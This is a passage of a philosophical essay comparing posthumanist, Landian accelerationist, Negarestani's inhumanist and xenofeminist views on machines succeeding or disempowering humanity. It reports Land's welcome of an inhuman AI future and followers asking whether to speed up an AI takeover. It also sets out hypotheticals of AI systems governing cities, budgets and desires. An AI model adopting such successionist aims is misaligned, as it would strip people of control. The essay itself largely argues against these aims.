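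Posthumanists have a good answer to Ahn. According to Herbrechter, people entangled with other beings still have a huge responsibility to decide on behalf of the humans and nonhumans they live with. Haraway similarly argued for pleasure in confusing boundaries and responsibility in constructing them.

If people bear a responsibility that cows and rivers do not, as this answer implies, then there is something distinctive about people after all. Posthumanists can accept this, because having a special duty doesn't mean that you matter more. Parents, for example, have duties to a baby that the baby doesn't have to them. But some posthumanists will be unwilling to accept it. The political theorist Jane Bennett, whom *Renewing Humanism Against the Anthropocene* quotes, objects to treating politics as an "exclusively human domain" and wants theorists to recognize the agency of matter. A flood can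 decide an election, but nobody can hold a river to account for it, and Ahn is right that a political movement needs somebody who can be held to account.

### No one at the top

Successionists can draw on posthumanist thought to argue that machines are equal to humans, but not that machines rank higher. Equality would not give machines the right to displace humanity.

The successionist argument depends on ranking beings, usually by intelligence, with machines above humans. Humanists also ranked beings by their reason, but put Man at the top. Posthumanists object to ranking beings this way at all. Hayles, interviewed for Right Click Save's *When We Became Posthuman*, treats the belief that human cognition is superior as one of the causes of the ecological crisis. Teaching everyone that machine cognition is superior instead would be an odd remedy. Successionists who accuse their opponents of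 speciesism share the posthumanist objection to placing humans above other beings, but not the objection to the ranking itself.

But equal standing alone doesn't rule out replacing people with machines one for one. If eight billion people died out and eight billion machines with minds took their place, a theorist who only counted equals might see no loss. Violent replacement is easy to condemn, because living people have a claim not to be killed. Peaceful decline is harder to condemn because nobody is killed, so posthumanists have to rely on embodiment and interdependence. People live among crops, dogs and the bacteria in their own guts, and their warm bodies, which wear out, shape how they think. A separately built machine would carry on none of this. If it no longer needed the living world, it would have no stake in keeping that world alive, and it would closely resemble the self Haraway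 describes as "untied at last from all dependency".

This interdependence seems a good reason to reject replacing humanity with machines, and we can infer that Haraway, Hayles and Braidotti would reject it. It is a weaker reason to oppose human extinction as such, because much of the living world might do better without us. MacCormack could accept the argument about interdependence and still favour human extinction.

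Posthumanists find transformation the easiest case to accept. Hayles, in *The end of being human*, argues that the separation of the human from the artificial is an illusion, so the woman who takes drugs against ageing and the daughter who edits her children's genes have not crossed any sacred line. They would ask whether anyone was forced. Haraway admired Octavia Butler's novel *Dawn*, in which extraterrestrials rescue the survivors of a nuclear war and then coerce them into mixing their genes with those of their rescuers, and she filed it under "promising and dangerous monsters". The grandchild who becomes software is another matter. Hayles would stop there, as Noonan does, but her reason is different. Noonan thinks the grandchild has left humanity behind, whereas Hayles doubts that a mind can leave its body and still be the same mind. (Her criticism of uploading is stated; its application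 to the grandchild is inferred.)

Critical posthumanists offer much less help on disempowerment. They have spent decades attacking the wish for mastery, which makes it awkward for them to object when humanity loses control. A supporter of handing control to machines could reply that, by their own account, humans have always shared agency with machines, and the machines' share is now growing.

Haraway comes closest to a reply. She warned of a society split in two, with most people stuck in "general redundancy and impotence" under technologies of control that ranged from entertainment to surveillance. She was judging something close to the disempowerment case, although she was thinking of machines controlled by an elite. She was reassuring about the machines themselves: "We can be responsible for machines; they do not dominate or threaten us." Her reassurance relied on the view that the machine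 is part of us. That view is plausible for a pacemaker or a keyboard, but much less so for a system that makes its own plans and carries them out without supervision.

A city might hand its planning to an AI system that weighs the interests of the river and the migrating birds as well as those of commuters, and does so more fairly than any council did. A Marxist humanist would object that the residents no longer govern themselves. A posthumanist would have to hesitate, because the system treats fairly the beings whom humanists ignored. Herbrechter, in answering Ahn, gives people the responsibility to decide but does not explain why they should keep it once something else carries it out better. Posthumanists have said much more about whose interests should count in a decision than about who should make it.

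## Can intelligence outgrow humanity without abandoning it?

Haraway was confident that people could be responsible for their machines, but the British philosopher Nick Land thinks people were never really in charge of them. In the 1990s, he argued that capitalism was building an intelligence that would leave humanity behind, and he welcomed this. The Iranian philosopher Reza Negarestani, who was influenced by Land early on, agrees that intelligence need not stay human. But he reaches this view by taking humanism seriously, and he thinks humanity could survive the change because being human never depended on having a human body.

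### Desire, capital and artificial intelligence

Land starts from *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), by the philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari, both on the French left. Psychoanalysts had usually treated desire as a person's sense of lacking something, but Deleuze and Guattari treat it as a kind of production. Triple Ampersand's *Skeletal Frameworks Against Abject Rot* (2020) quotes them calling desire "a machine, a synthesis of machines". They use "machine" to mean anything that connects to other things and makes something flow. A baby's mouth and its mother's breast form a machine, and no self has to decide to want milk first. A weaver, her loom and the loan that paid for it form another.

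Land goes further and removes the person from this account entirely. "Things are exactly as they operate," he writes in "Machinic Desire" (1993), so it makes no difference to him whether a part of the machine is a human being.

Land thinks capital works by positive feedback. A thermostat uses negative feedback, switching the heating off when the room gets warm, whereas a microphone held next to its own loudspeaker produces positive feedback, and the sound grows into a howl. In Land's picture, the mill owner of 1830 buys a faster loom to undercut his rivals, who then buy faster looms themselves, and the profits pay engineers to design the next loom, all without anyone having to want the overall result.

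Sooner or later, the owners have a reason to automate the engineers too. Once machines design better machines, the loop no longer has to pass through people, who were only a temporary means. In "Circuitries", quoted in Lê's *Spirit in the Crypt* (2019), Land calls it "utterly superstitious" to think that human dominion over culture will last for centuries, and says that the future of thinking lies in "a becoming inhuman of cognition". He was blunter in "Meltdown", a 1994 conference talk, where he said that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future".

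Land also describes the history of capitalism as "an invasion from the future". In *Nick Land the dark magus of AI*, d'Ancona takes this as a claim about backward causation, in which AI is in effect already in touch with its own future. A more sober interpretation is that an imagined future can change the present without anything travelling back in time. For example, investors pay for a chip factory today because of what they expect machines to do in ten years. This interpretation is enough to support Land's prediction, but not his suggestion that the outcome is already settled, since investors are often wrong.

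### How Land left the left

In *The no-human future* (Aeon, June 2026), the philosopher Vincent Lê traces how Land's politics changed. Lê thinks Land's aim throughout was to attack human narcissism. Land's earliest essays attacked capitalist imperialism, and around 1988 he thought an insurrection against capitalism was the best way to stop people from imagining that the universe revolves around them. By 1993, he had begun to think capitalist technology did this better. In 1995, he and the cyberfeminist Sadie Plant founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit at Warwick, which mixed philosophy with fiction, rave culture and the occult. He resigned from the university in the late 1990s, later moved to Shanghai, and became a leading figure of the neo-reactionary right, which despises democracy.

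That explanation is plausible, and it shows where Land parted from the left. Althusser dropped "man" from his theory because he wanted to understand exploitation and help end it. Land kept the left's hostility to fixed identities but made the attack on "man" the goal, abandoning the people it was meant to help. If the purpose of a revolution is to break up families, nations and selves, a world market may well do it more effectively than a communist party. *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* makes this claim: "Capital revolutionizes itself more thoroughly than any extrinsic 'revolution' possibly could."

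Deleuze and Guattari had warned that capitalism uproots people, which they call deterritorialization, but always ties them down again. A young woman who leaves her village for a factory escapes her father's authority but then answers to a foreman and a landlord, and she may encounter a nationalist party that promises to restore the village. *Skeletal Frameworks Against Abject Rot* accuses Land of ignoring this. His own career is some evidence for the charge, since he set out to dissolve every authority and ended up admiring capitalism's most authoritarian tendencies.

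He is also a less thorough antihumanist than he seems. For Althusser, history has no author. Land gives it a destination and a leading character that uses people for its own ends, though the character is not human. (Marx called capital an "automatic subject", but hardly as a compliment.)

Land didn't call any of this accelerationism. The critic Benjamin Noys coined the term in 2010 for theorists who wanted to radicalize capitalism until it broke, and it has since spread to people with little in common. Lê distinguishes Land from white supremacists such as the man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in 2019 and hoped that chaos would lead to a white state. He also distinguishes him from the "effective accelerationists" of the technology industry, who expect unrestricted AI to make human lives better. The Spectator's *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'*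 reports that the investor Marc Andreessen lists Land as a "patron saint". But Andreessen writes in his manifesto that "All the machines work for us", while Land thinks it is closer to the truth that humans work for the machines.

Lê concludes that Land's ideas are reaching mainstream politics and technology in "distorted and partial forms", with an audience that ranges from the broadcaster Tucker Carlson to Silicon Valley entrepreneurs. But some of Land's readers seem to understand him well. Kritik Bakış describes followers in San Francisco who ask whether they should try to bring about an AI takeover as fast as possible instead of trying to stop it.

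### Acceleration without capital

In 2013, two left-wing theorists, Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, published a manifesto for what people soon called left accelerationism. They shared Land's impatience with a left that had retreated into small, local projects and distrusted technology, but they thought he had mistaken speed for acceleration. They argued that capitalism moves fast only within fixed limits. Companies release a slightly better phone each year, while patents and the search for quick profits hold back more ambitious work. Srnicek and Williams wanted to take over capitalism's technology, logistics and methods of modelling the economy, and use them to reduce work and plan production. One of their precedents was Cybersyn, a project in which Salvador Allende's government in Chile tried to coordinate factories by computer.

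The "Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics" treats as shortsighted Nick Land's hope that a planetary intelligence will discard human beings as a drag on its growth. It aims for collective self-mastery and seeks to recover the old dream of expanding beyond the earth and our present bodies, so it is much friendlier to transforming humanity than to replacing it.

Land replied that they had drawn a "wholly artificial distinction" between capitalism and technological acceleration. "Wholly" is too strong, since the Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit and the internet began as an American military project. Land also calls science an exclusively capitalist phenomenon, but the Babylonians practiced astronomy long before capitalism existed.

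He could make a better argument about competition. Suppose a socialist country takes over its AI companies and develops the technology slowly, with a vote at every stage. If a rival country doesn't slow down, the socialist planners will face much the same pressure as the mill owner did. Taking machines away from private owners doesn't end rivalry between states, and the manifesto contains little about how to end it. Negarestani, who praised the manifesto in 2014, later found a different gap in left accelerationism. In an interview with Gironi, in *Engineering the World, Crafting the Mind*, he asks where its plan for education is, since people have to learn to govern themselves before they can govern an economy.

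### Why welcome it?

Even if Land's prediction is right, we would still need a reason to be pleased about it. In the closing passage of the essay, which Science and Culture Today reproduces, Lê says that Land finds a future without humans joyous because he is committed to an "absolute — if inhuman — knowing of the real". On this view, all we can contribute is "to simply get out of the way", and a superintelligence that outlives us will finally show that we were never the measure of things.

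But human extinction can't teach people anything, because nobody would be left to learn. The machines may know a great deal about the real, but that gives people no obvious reason to die for the machines' education. Nor would our defeat refute anything we believe, just as a tsunami that kills a geologist doesn't cast doubt on geology. Astronomers have already begun to cure people of thinking that the universe revolves around them, so that aim doesn't require killing anyone.

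Land's other arguments appeal to success. He says that an intelligence that improves itself will out-compete one that doesn't. In his lecture *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), Negarestani grants this for the sake of argument but denies that anything follows about what ought to happen. Rats from ships often wipe out an island's ground-nesting birds, and we don't conclude that the rats deserved the island. Land also argues that if we can reach everything we want only through Pythia, his name for an oracle-like AI, then Pythia is what we really want. Negarestani replies that he needs oxygen to write, but what he wants is to write.

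Lê defends Land on this point in *Spirit in the Crypt*. People tend to find reasons that flatter them, but reality doesn't depend on what they think, so an automatic test may be more objective than a discussion. Land's model is Bitcoin, whose network rejects an already spent coin without any debate. There is some truth in this, since an engineer can argue well for a bridge that then falls down. However, a test settles only the question it was designed for. The Bitcoin network can check that a payment for drugs isn't a duplicate, but not whether the buyer should have bought them. Similarly, a contest between humans and machines would test only whether machines can displace us.

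So Land's prediction deserves attention, but he gives no good reason to welcome it. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) draws roughly this conclusion. It calls Land the sharpest thinker of accelerationism and proposes using his arguments to find a moral outlook that doesn't give up on human agency.

### How humanism becomes inhumanism

Negarestani grew up in Shiraz, partly during the Iran–Iraq war, and studied systems engineering. His first book, *Cyclonopedia* (2008), owed a good deal to Land. By 2018 he was telling Gironi that Land was a conservative and a social Darwinist whose exciting prose hid conventional ideas. Negarestani calls himself a "hopeless leftist".

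Negarestani (2014) set out his alternative in a two-part essay. In *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part I*, he begins by asking what makes a being human in the sense that matters, and distinguishes sentience from sapience. A sentient creature feels things and responds to them. A sapient one can also give reasons and ask others for theirs. You could train a parrot to say "red" whenever it sees a tomato, but a child who calls the tomato red also knows that it must be coloured and can't be green all over, and she can take it back if someone shows her that the light was misleading. She has entered what the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars called the space of reasons.

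To be human, in this sense, is to take on commitments. Making a claim commits you to whatever follows from it, including things you never thought of. Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1776 that all men are created equal, and he owned slaves. In 1791 Benjamin Banneker, a free Black astronomer, sent him an almanac he had calculated himself, and quoted Jefferson's own sentence in the letter that came with it. Jefferson could not consistently hold on to both the sentence and the slaves. Anyone who accepts the consequence also has to revise the starting point, because "all men" now covers people whom the author had in practice left out. (The example isn't Negarestani's, but it fits his account.)

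He describes this as revision that works backward from the future: consequences we discover later change what our earlier commitments amount to. This is a much better idea than Land's invasion because it doesn't require a machine to act backward in time.

*The Labor of the Inhuman, Part II* (Negarestani, 2014) applies the same reasoning to humanism itself. Only reason can assess reasons, since anyone who argues that reason is unreliable is already using it. If being human consists in taking part in reasoning, then a commitment to humanity is a commitment to follow reason wherever it leads, even when it overturns our picture of ourselves. Negarestani calls this a "revisionary program over which human has no hold" and describes rational agency as "not personal, individual, or necessarily biological". Humanists who carry their commitment through will therefore arrive at *inhumanism*, the view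 that commitment to humanity requires revising without limit what "human" means. Negarestani borrows Foucault's image of a face drawn in sand and erased by the sea, but in his version the sea is reason, which keeps washing away one portrait and making room for another.

The argument strongly supports the claim that any portrait of the human *may* need revision, but it doesn't follow that every part of the portrait will be discarded. A chemist can agree that any theory is open to revision and still expect the periodic table to survive. Noonan could argue within the space of reasons that bodily need is worth keeping, and Negarestani would have to consider his argument.

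A more serious problem is that Negarestani's opening definition locates humanity in sapience and leaves sentience to biology. This excludes Marx's "suffering, conditioned and limited creature" from the start, without any argument that hunger and grief don't matter. A humanist who thought that being human meant both reasoning and having needs could accept everything Negarestani says about commitments and still reach a different conclusion about machines.

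### Against the worshippers and the vandals

Besides Land, Negarestani opposes both essentialist humanists and antihumanists. *The Inhuman (shortened version)*, a later summary of his argument, says that the two positions are basically alike, since both infer what we should do from a description of what we are. Essentialists think that people have a fixed nature and conclude that we must protect it, while antihumanists play down that nature and conclude that people should be humbler or give up their claims. In the 2025 lecture, Negarestani says that one side worships the portrait and the other vandalizes it. For example, a bishop might forbid gene editing because human nature is sacred, and a cynic might allow any edit because we are only apes, but neither discusses whether a particular edit would be a good idea.

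This is a good criticism of Land, who treats the smallness of human beings as if it settled what should become of them, but not of Althusser, who drew no such conclusion from his antihumanism.

Marx is harder to classify. Steinhoff reads him as saying that human nature consists in changing our own nature. If so, Marx already thought the human essence was open to revision, and his view is close to inhumanism. Negarestani's quarrel is with what he calls "kitsch Marxism", which criticizes everything and proposes nothing. He complains that the kitsch Marxist responds to every suggestion by asking "who decides?" That is a very good question when the proposal is to revise the human being without limit, though it is easy to sympathize with his complaint.

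He seems to have moved towards it since. In the shortened version, he says he now has "some critical objections" to the essay but leaves them for another occasion. The 2025 lecture doesn't retract the argument. But in 2014 he stressed that people can't control the revision, and he now says that claims must meet counterarguments in public, that institutions must be able to reverse decisions, and that the inhuman is a force inside the human that doesn't justify "antihuman liquidation". He doesn't identify these points as the objections he had in mind, but they are what the earlier essay most needed.

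### Bringing up a machine

*Intelligence and Spirit* (2018), Negarestani's second book, examines what it would take for a machine to be a mind. According to Negarestani and Mackay in *Reengineering Philosophy*, it opens by asking what it would mean to speak philosophically of an artificial general intelligence with capacities at least equal to our own. Lê explains the book's answer chapter by chapter.

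Negarestani imagines an automaton called K, which has sensors and a few programmed goals. In a scene borrowed from *2001: A Space Odyssey*, it detects something grey and fuzzy, a monkey, come out from behind a bush and approach a black slab. K can track and remember the movement, but it has no concept of a monkey or of itself. It then joins two other automata, S and M, who can already talk. They make sounds about the same scene, and K learns to match the sounds to what it detects. When their reports conflict with its own impressions, K learns that things can differ from how they appear, which Negarestani thinks it could never have discovered alone. Later it learns to combine sounds into sentences and to infer one claim from another, becoming a mind by growing up in a community.

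On this account, an artificial mind would have to share our capacity for reasoning, however different its body. Negarestani concludes that we needn't fear a malevolent superintelligence. In his view, a machine must have self-knowledge to pursue goals and improve itself, and one that really had self-knowledge and concepts could be argued out of its bad ideals.

Neither half of this is convincing. A chess program pursues checkmate effectively without knowing that it exists, so a machine could be dangerous long before it was a mind in Negarestani's sense. And a being that can revise its goals for good reasons may not do so. Jefferson, for example, understood Banneker's letter and replied to it politely, but kept his slaves.

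*A Darkness unto Itself*, a response essay in Triple Ampersand, concedes part of this. It keeps the book's account as a criterion of rational agency, but argues that the book's "developmental picture" should no longer be taken as the likely path of today's AI. Current systems can become better at operating in the world without acquiring the rational integration that goes with sapience. Companies are building systems that act more and more like a cleverer version of K, but without K's upbringing.

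### If machines carry on alone

Machines that fully met Negarestani's standard would argue, keep promises and amend their laws when someone found a flaw in them. If such machines existed in 2300 and human beings had died out by peaceful decline, would humanity have ended?

For Negarestani, "human" is a title that can pass to anything capable of rational authority and responsibility, "whether an animal or a machine". Humanity therefore seems to survive intact even if machines replace human beings, which raises the question of whether he can object to the replacement at all. The replies below are inferred from his premises.

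He can certainly object to violence. New holders of a right don't usually take it from existing ones, as men kept the vote when women won it, so his calling the title a "transferable right" need not mean that humans lose it. The 2025 lecture adds that rational agents owe one another recognition and must not dominate one another, so machines that killed people or pushed them aside would violate the norms by which they had earned the title. He can also object to powerful machines that can't answer for what they do. Replacement by such machines would end humanity in his sense as well as the ordinary one. Both objections make him stricter than Land, and than any successionist who asks only that the successor be more intelligent.

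He might add that people must take part in revising the human, since he wants the work to proceed by "communal assessment". That protects people while they exist, but it doesn't require that they go on existing. If everyone freely decided not to have children, a later assembly made up only of machines would exclude nobody.

So Negarestani can object to most of the ways machines might come to carry on alone, but he has no clear objection to the result if they got there fairly. The world of 2300 would lack hunger, warm bodies and perhaps feeling of any kind, but he counted all of that as biology at the outset. *Intelligence and Spirit* makes the problem worse by separating the interests of thinking from the interests of life. He does this for a good purpose, to answer nihilists who say that the eventual death of the universe makes all our reasons pointless. His answer works equally well against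 HE's despair about the sun in Lyotard's dialogue. But having separated life's interests from thought's, he will find it awkward to defend the living once thought can continue without them.

Reasoning machines might decide for themselves that a world with feeling creatures is better than one without, and they might even bring humans back. Negarestani's theory allows for this but doesn't guarantee it.

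### Changing ourselves and losing control

Negarestani comes close to stating a position on the transformation case. He wants people to re-engineer themselves by rules that they have made and can correct, so he would not object in principle to the anti-ageing drugs or the edited genes. The grandchild who carries on as software would still be human as long as she could give and ask for reasons. He would want the family to answer to other people for the changes and be able to undo them if they went wrong, which is hard with genes. Land rejects this caution. He would probably regard the family as a brief stage in the migration of thought out of human beings, and see no value in descent from us rather than from a data centre (inferred). Lê says that Land has no interest in preserving any human populations.

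Land thinks that something like disempowerment has been going on for as long as capitalism has. He uses the term "Human Security System" for people's resistance to whatever comes from outside. An August 2025 essay in Triple Ampersand explains this system as a kind of negative feedback that always tends toward balance. A handover would mean that this feedback had finally failed. We can infer that he would not mind, though he would see little point in keeping people comfortable afterwards.

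Negarestani rejects disempowerment when nobody can question the AI in charge. In the 2025 lecture, he says that a system people can only admire, fear or obey "is not a partner in reason. It is a sovereign." He therefore has a reason, which critical posthumanists lack, for people to keep a say even when a machine's decisions are fairer than theirs.

This demand is compatible with another of his, although the two seem to conflict. The shortened version ends with an instruction to "Liberate that which liberates itself from you", because keeping a rational agent as a tool is slavery. If an AI system really is a rational agent, we must free it, and we will then have less control over it. But a freed slave gains authority over his own life, not over his former owner's. A freed AI would likewise have no more right to run a country than any other newcomer, and would have to persuade people like everyone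 else.

An AI that runs the economy might be extremely good at persuading people. Suppose it answers every challenge with sound reasons, but a minister would need forty years to read and check its case for this year's budget. She is free to object, and the system would revise the budget if she found a mistake. Negarestani requires that power "remain intelligible enough to be corrected", and another machine could certainly correct this one. That would meet his requirement unless the budget has to be intelligible to the minister herself, and it is not clear why it should be under his definition of the human.

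## What would xenofeminists accept and refuse?

Negarestani has no clear objection to humanity dying out peacefully and reasoning machines carrying on. Xenofeminists share much of his confidence in reason, but their politics starts from people's needs.

Laboria Cuboniks, a collective of six writers, set out the position in *Xenofeminism* (2015), which has 27 short sections numbered like computer memory addresses. The collective's name is an anagram of Nicolas Bourbaki, the pseudonym of a group of French mathematicians. The six met in 2014 at a philosophy summer school in Berlin, where accelerationism kept coming up, and one of them, the theorist Helen Hester, asked what a feminist version would look like. In *Doing Gender*, an interview in The Quietus, she recalls that they wanted to strip accelerationism "for parts" instead of rejecting it outright.

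### "If nature is unjust, change nature!"

The manifesto's main claim, summed up in its closing slogan, is that nothing is justified just because it is natural. Short sight is natural, for example, but most people accept that opticians should correct it. The collective has in mind queer and trans people, disabled people, and women who face discrimination over pregnancy, all of whom have heard nature blamed for their situation.

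Laboria Cuboniks also hold that nature is all there is, and that technology can manipulate any of it. The second claim is too strong, since nobody can manipulate the speed of light. But they need only the weaker claim that nothing is off limits just because it is natural.

Even the weaker claim affects both sides of the argument about AI. The collective refuses to let nature serve as "a basis for any political justification whatsoever", which rules out both the objection that machine successors are unnatural and the successionist argument that AI is the next step in evolution.

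They also deny that reason is masculine. Men have dominated science, but the collective thinks feminists "concede defeat" when they conclude from this that reason is inherently patriarchal. Better measurement can correct science that is bad for women. In 2013, for example, American regulators halved the recommended dose of the sleeping drug zolpidem for women, because women clear it from their bodies more slowly.

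Xenofeminists do not see technology as progressive in itself. Its tools carry serious risks, and companies mostly use them to sell things. Like the accelerationist manifesto, the xenofeminist one calls for people to repurpose these tools, but it has more specific aims, including fairer access to contraceptives and medicines and an end to dangerous work for little or no pay.

### More alienation?

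The manifesto's most provocative claim is that building freedom takes "not less but more alienation". This sounds perverse to readers of Marx. His alienated factory worker follows somebody else's orders to make things that somebody else owns, and it is hard to see how more of that would free her.

The collective mostly uses "alienation" in another sense, to mean distance from what once seemed given. Suppose a girl grows up in a village where everyone thinks it natural for wives to obey their husbands. She moves to a city, and when she visits home the custom looks strange to her. She no longer quite belongs there, but she can now ask whether the custom is any good. Alienation of this kind helps to make people free because they rarely try to change what they cannot imagine being different.

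A person can want more of the girl's alienation and less of the factory worker's, and Laboria Cuboniks seem to want both, since they complain about women's monotonous, badly paid work in electronics and aim to abolish class. But they don't separate the two senses of alienation. They ask whether we have ever been anything but alienated, which suggests a permanent condition, whereas Marx thought communism would end the alienation he described.

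The Marxist critic Jules Joanne Gleeson objected that alienation is a feature of class domination, and that praising it is baffling to anyone schooled in Marxism. Heft (2021), in *Xenofeminism*, replies that the xenofeminist collective wants to abolish class domination, and that the alienation it affirms is the loss of a supposedly authentic self. Heft is right about the collective's aims but less convincing when he finds a longing for authenticity in the young Marx, who denied that communism would be a return to primitive simplicity.

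Xenofeminists and Marx are therefore closer than their vocabulary suggests. The main difference is that a xenofeminist, like Haraway, can object to the factory job without a theory of lost human nature. Using the word "alienation" was probably a mistake. Lucca Fraser, one of the six, later called it "needlessly confusing", and another member, Patricia Reed, told Heft that the manifesto had not theorized alienation adequately.

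### Hormones and home-made medicine

Hester developed the programme in her book *Xenofeminism* (2018), which she presents as one interpretation among several. Her main examples are medical. In the early 1970s, before the Supreme Court decided Roe v. Wade, abortion was illegal in most American states. Feminist self-help groups used the Del-Em, a suction device made from a jar, a syringe and tubing, to end early pregnancies without a doctor. Today some trans people buy hormones online because their doctors refuse to prescribe them or the waiting lists are too long.

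Hester told an interviewer that acting as your own doctor is risky, and that she sees it as self-defence for people with no better option. She wants trained prescribers, accountable institutions and access for as many people as possible. The manifesto takes a similar position. It welcomes the fact that online pharmacies have weakened the gatekeepers, but adds that replacing bureaucrats with a market is no victory in itself. Its stated hope is free, open-source medicine, developed without recklessly endangering lives.

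Home-made medicine can also change official medicine. According to Hester in The Quietus, the Royal College of Psychiatrists acknowledged that patients refused hormones would find them elsewhere, so GPs are advised to write temporary prescriptions for people waiting to see a specialist.

Xenofeminists judge a technology by whether it lets people do more with their lives, whether those who need it can get it, and who answers for the harm if it goes wrong. How advanced it is hardly matters, so a jar and some tubing can be a better xenofeminist technology than a data centre.

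The collective's "gender abolitionism" works in a similar way. The manifesto says "Let a hundred sexes bloom!", so abolition doesn't mean making everyone alike. Hester hopes for so many ways of living as a man, a woman or neither that gender stops being a useful way to sort people. Her interviewer asked whether anyone could abolish national borders by drawing more of them, and she answered that it depends on what you want to abolish. That is a fair answer, because a new border can keep people out in a way that a new gender doesn't.

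### Two Marxist readings

New Proposals ended its issue on Marxism and transhumanism with two articles on xenofeminism. Its editors summarize Heft's article as presenting xenofeminism as a fusion of Marxism and transhumanism. Heft thinks transhumanism inherited from humanism the idea of a rational person who knows himself and sets out to improve himself. He doubts that such a person exists. He says he is one person when he writes as a scholar and quite another when he chats to his bartender, and he denies that a real self lies underneath. Without that self, transhumanism becomes a project of constant change with no fixed idea of who is changing, and "humanism becomes an empty set". He calls xenofeminism the "corrupted heir" to this project. Xenofeminism's Marxist side, which he traces through Deleuze and Guattari, is the idea that capitalism dissolves old social bonds. Xenofeminists want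 to use that tendency to dissolve gender.

The claim that the human is an empty set is more radical than the manifesto and creates a problem for it. The collective wants a politics built from "the needs of every human", but if the set is empty, there are no humans to have those needs. Heft may talk differently to his bartender and his colleagues, but his different selves share one body, which needs treatment if he breaks his leg.

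Gordon (2022), in *Left Accelerationism, Transhumanism and the Dialectic*, values the xenofeminist manifesto for being concrete. He criticizes Srnicek and Williams, and Aaron Bastani, for imagining an enhanced human being in whom the conflict between labour and capital has already been resolved, while saying too little about how people working today could bring this about. A warehouse packer would learn from them what life might be like after capitalism, but not what she could do about her shifts. Gordon thinks the manifesto is a better basis for class politics because it deals with production as it is now organized.

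The manifesto names terrible factory conditions, and the electronic waste from rich countries that ends up in Ghanaian villages, as problems to put right, but it doesn't explain how the villagers would gain any say over the electronics industry. Gordon shows that xenofeminists pay more attention than left accelerationists to who gets hurt, but not that they know much more about how to stop it. The New Proposals editors say only that xenofeminism might lead them to revise their low opinion of left accelerationism.

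### Who is "we"?

The collective would let people re-engineer anything, as long as they do it to serve "the needs of every human". The artist and researcher Annie Goh doubts that the collective's idea of "every human" includes everyone. In *Appropriating the Alien*, Goh (2019) recalls that somebody asked about the prefix "xeno" at the manifesto's launch in Berlin, and that the answer included an admission that all six authors were white and from the Global North.

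Her criticism of their rationalism resembles Fanon's criticism of European humanism. She thinks nobody can take up the ideals of reason and universal humanity without dealing with what empires did in their name. She also objects that the sentence "We are all alienated" puts a lecturer in Berlin and an undocumented cleaner in the same position. Aimé Césaire, who helped found the Negritude movement, described it as a struggle against alienation. American law still calls a foreigner an "alien", and a person facing deportation has little reason to want more alienation.

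Goh finds at least four meanings of "alien" in the manifesto: a general modern malaise, the exclusion of women, the creatures of science fiction, and Marx's worker. She also hears an echo of Nick Land, who is fond of the prefix "xeno". The shared prefix is weak evidence, but she also cites a sentence that Land and Sadie Plant published in 1994, "We are all foreigners now, no longer alienated but alien", which does resemble the manifesto's call for more alienation. However, Land wanted alienation to leave people behind, while the collective wants it to serve people's needs.

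The best reply to Goh about reason is that critics of empire used it too. Banneker told Jefferson to apply the idea of equality and did not dismiss it as European. Laboria Cuboniks themselves warn against a false universalism that mistakes male for sexless and white for raceless. In The Quietus, Hester concedes that alienation is "very clearly an unevenly distributed one", and says that people have to build the universal "we" rather than discover it.

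This answers Goh in principle, but her complaint is largely that the collective hasn't done the building, and this doesn't show that it has. Even the wording of its central promise varies. In the copy on the Glass Bead site, the needs are those of every human "regardless of race, ability, economic standing, or geographical position". In a copy taken from the collective's own site in 2016, the politics is "cutting across" these differences. The wording matters because a politics that disregards borders can't meet the needs of a woman whom a border keeps from a hospital.

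Heft defends the "we" less successfully. He says that its members share the position of being treated as Other because they are women. But this assumes that all women share a position, which Goh disputes, and the manifesto promises to meet men's needs as well. He is more convincing when he says that Goh expects too much from a manifesto.

Goh does praise some things, including the manifesto's support for trans people who take control of their own treatment and Hester's idea of "xeno-hospitality", which means alliances with people who are not like you. *Xenos* is Greek for a stranger, and hospitality may be the best sense of "alien" to keep in mind when the stranger is a machine, because a host can welcome a stranger without being displaced.

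### Changing the human

Neither the manifesto nor Hester's interview contains a verdict on machine successors, so nearly everything that follows is inference. The collective does explicitly accept re-engineering "gender and the human", so it has no objection in principle to the transformation case.

A xenofeminist would ask the same questions about the woman's anti-ageing drugs that Hester asks about hormones. If a company priced them so that only the rich could afford them, she would want cheap, properly tested copies. The daughter's gene editing is harder to judge, because the children whose genes she edits can't consent to it. The collective doesn't discuss this, but it says it doesn't want to reduce the world's sexual diversity. A xenofeminist would have reason to object if all parents chose the same fashionable traits for their children, even if each parent chose freely.

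For xenofeminists, the grandchild who carries on as software would lose nothing sacred by giving up her flesh. But if she ran on a company's secret code, she could not inspect or change herself, and would have less control over her mind than her grandmother had over her body. The collective's enthusiasm for open-source software would then become a demand that she be able to read and alter her own code. The collective has no answer to Hayles's doubt about whether the software would be the same mind.

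### Who pulls the strings?

Laboria Cuboniks want "freedom-to rather than simply freedom-from", meaning the ability to act as well as the absence of interference. People in the disempowerment case might be free from hunger and violence but no longer free to direct their common life. The collective also opposes values imposed from above and has "collective self-mastery" as a goal, so it should reject handing control even to a kind machine. Its call for "more alienation" doesn't count against this, because that phrase refers to the village girl's kind of alienation, whereas a people controlled by its own product is alienated in Marx's sense.

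In one awkward passage, the collective says it thinks that ideas spread through people like parasites and shape what they want. It proposes building a better parasite, one that "arouses the desires we want to desire". Advertisers already do something similar for money. An AI system could do it far better, perhaps by making people more generous and less inclined to scapegoat their neighbours, and could claim to be carrying out the collective's programme.

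A xenofeminist could answer that changing people's desires counts as self-mastery only if they choose the new desires themselves. A smoker who asks a hypnotist to cure her is still in charge of her life, but she isn't if he decides what she ought to want next. However, a system that had been shaping people's wishes for thirty years could get them to approve of almost anything. It would then be very hard to tell whether they had chosen it, and the manifesto gives no test for this.

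### An alien future

A successionist could quote several lines from the manifesto, but in context none of them supports replacing humanity. The collective wants an "alien future", demands social change for "all of our alien kin", and asks how we can become "hosts of this new world". The alien future is one that doesn't repeat the present and offers more than "the aisle, the assembly line, and the feed". The alien kin are the people the change is supposed to benefit. When the collective says that nothing is too sacred to re-engineer, it gives the purpose in the same sentence, which is to "widen our aperture of freedom". That clearly rules out violent replacement, because killing people doesn't widen their freedom.

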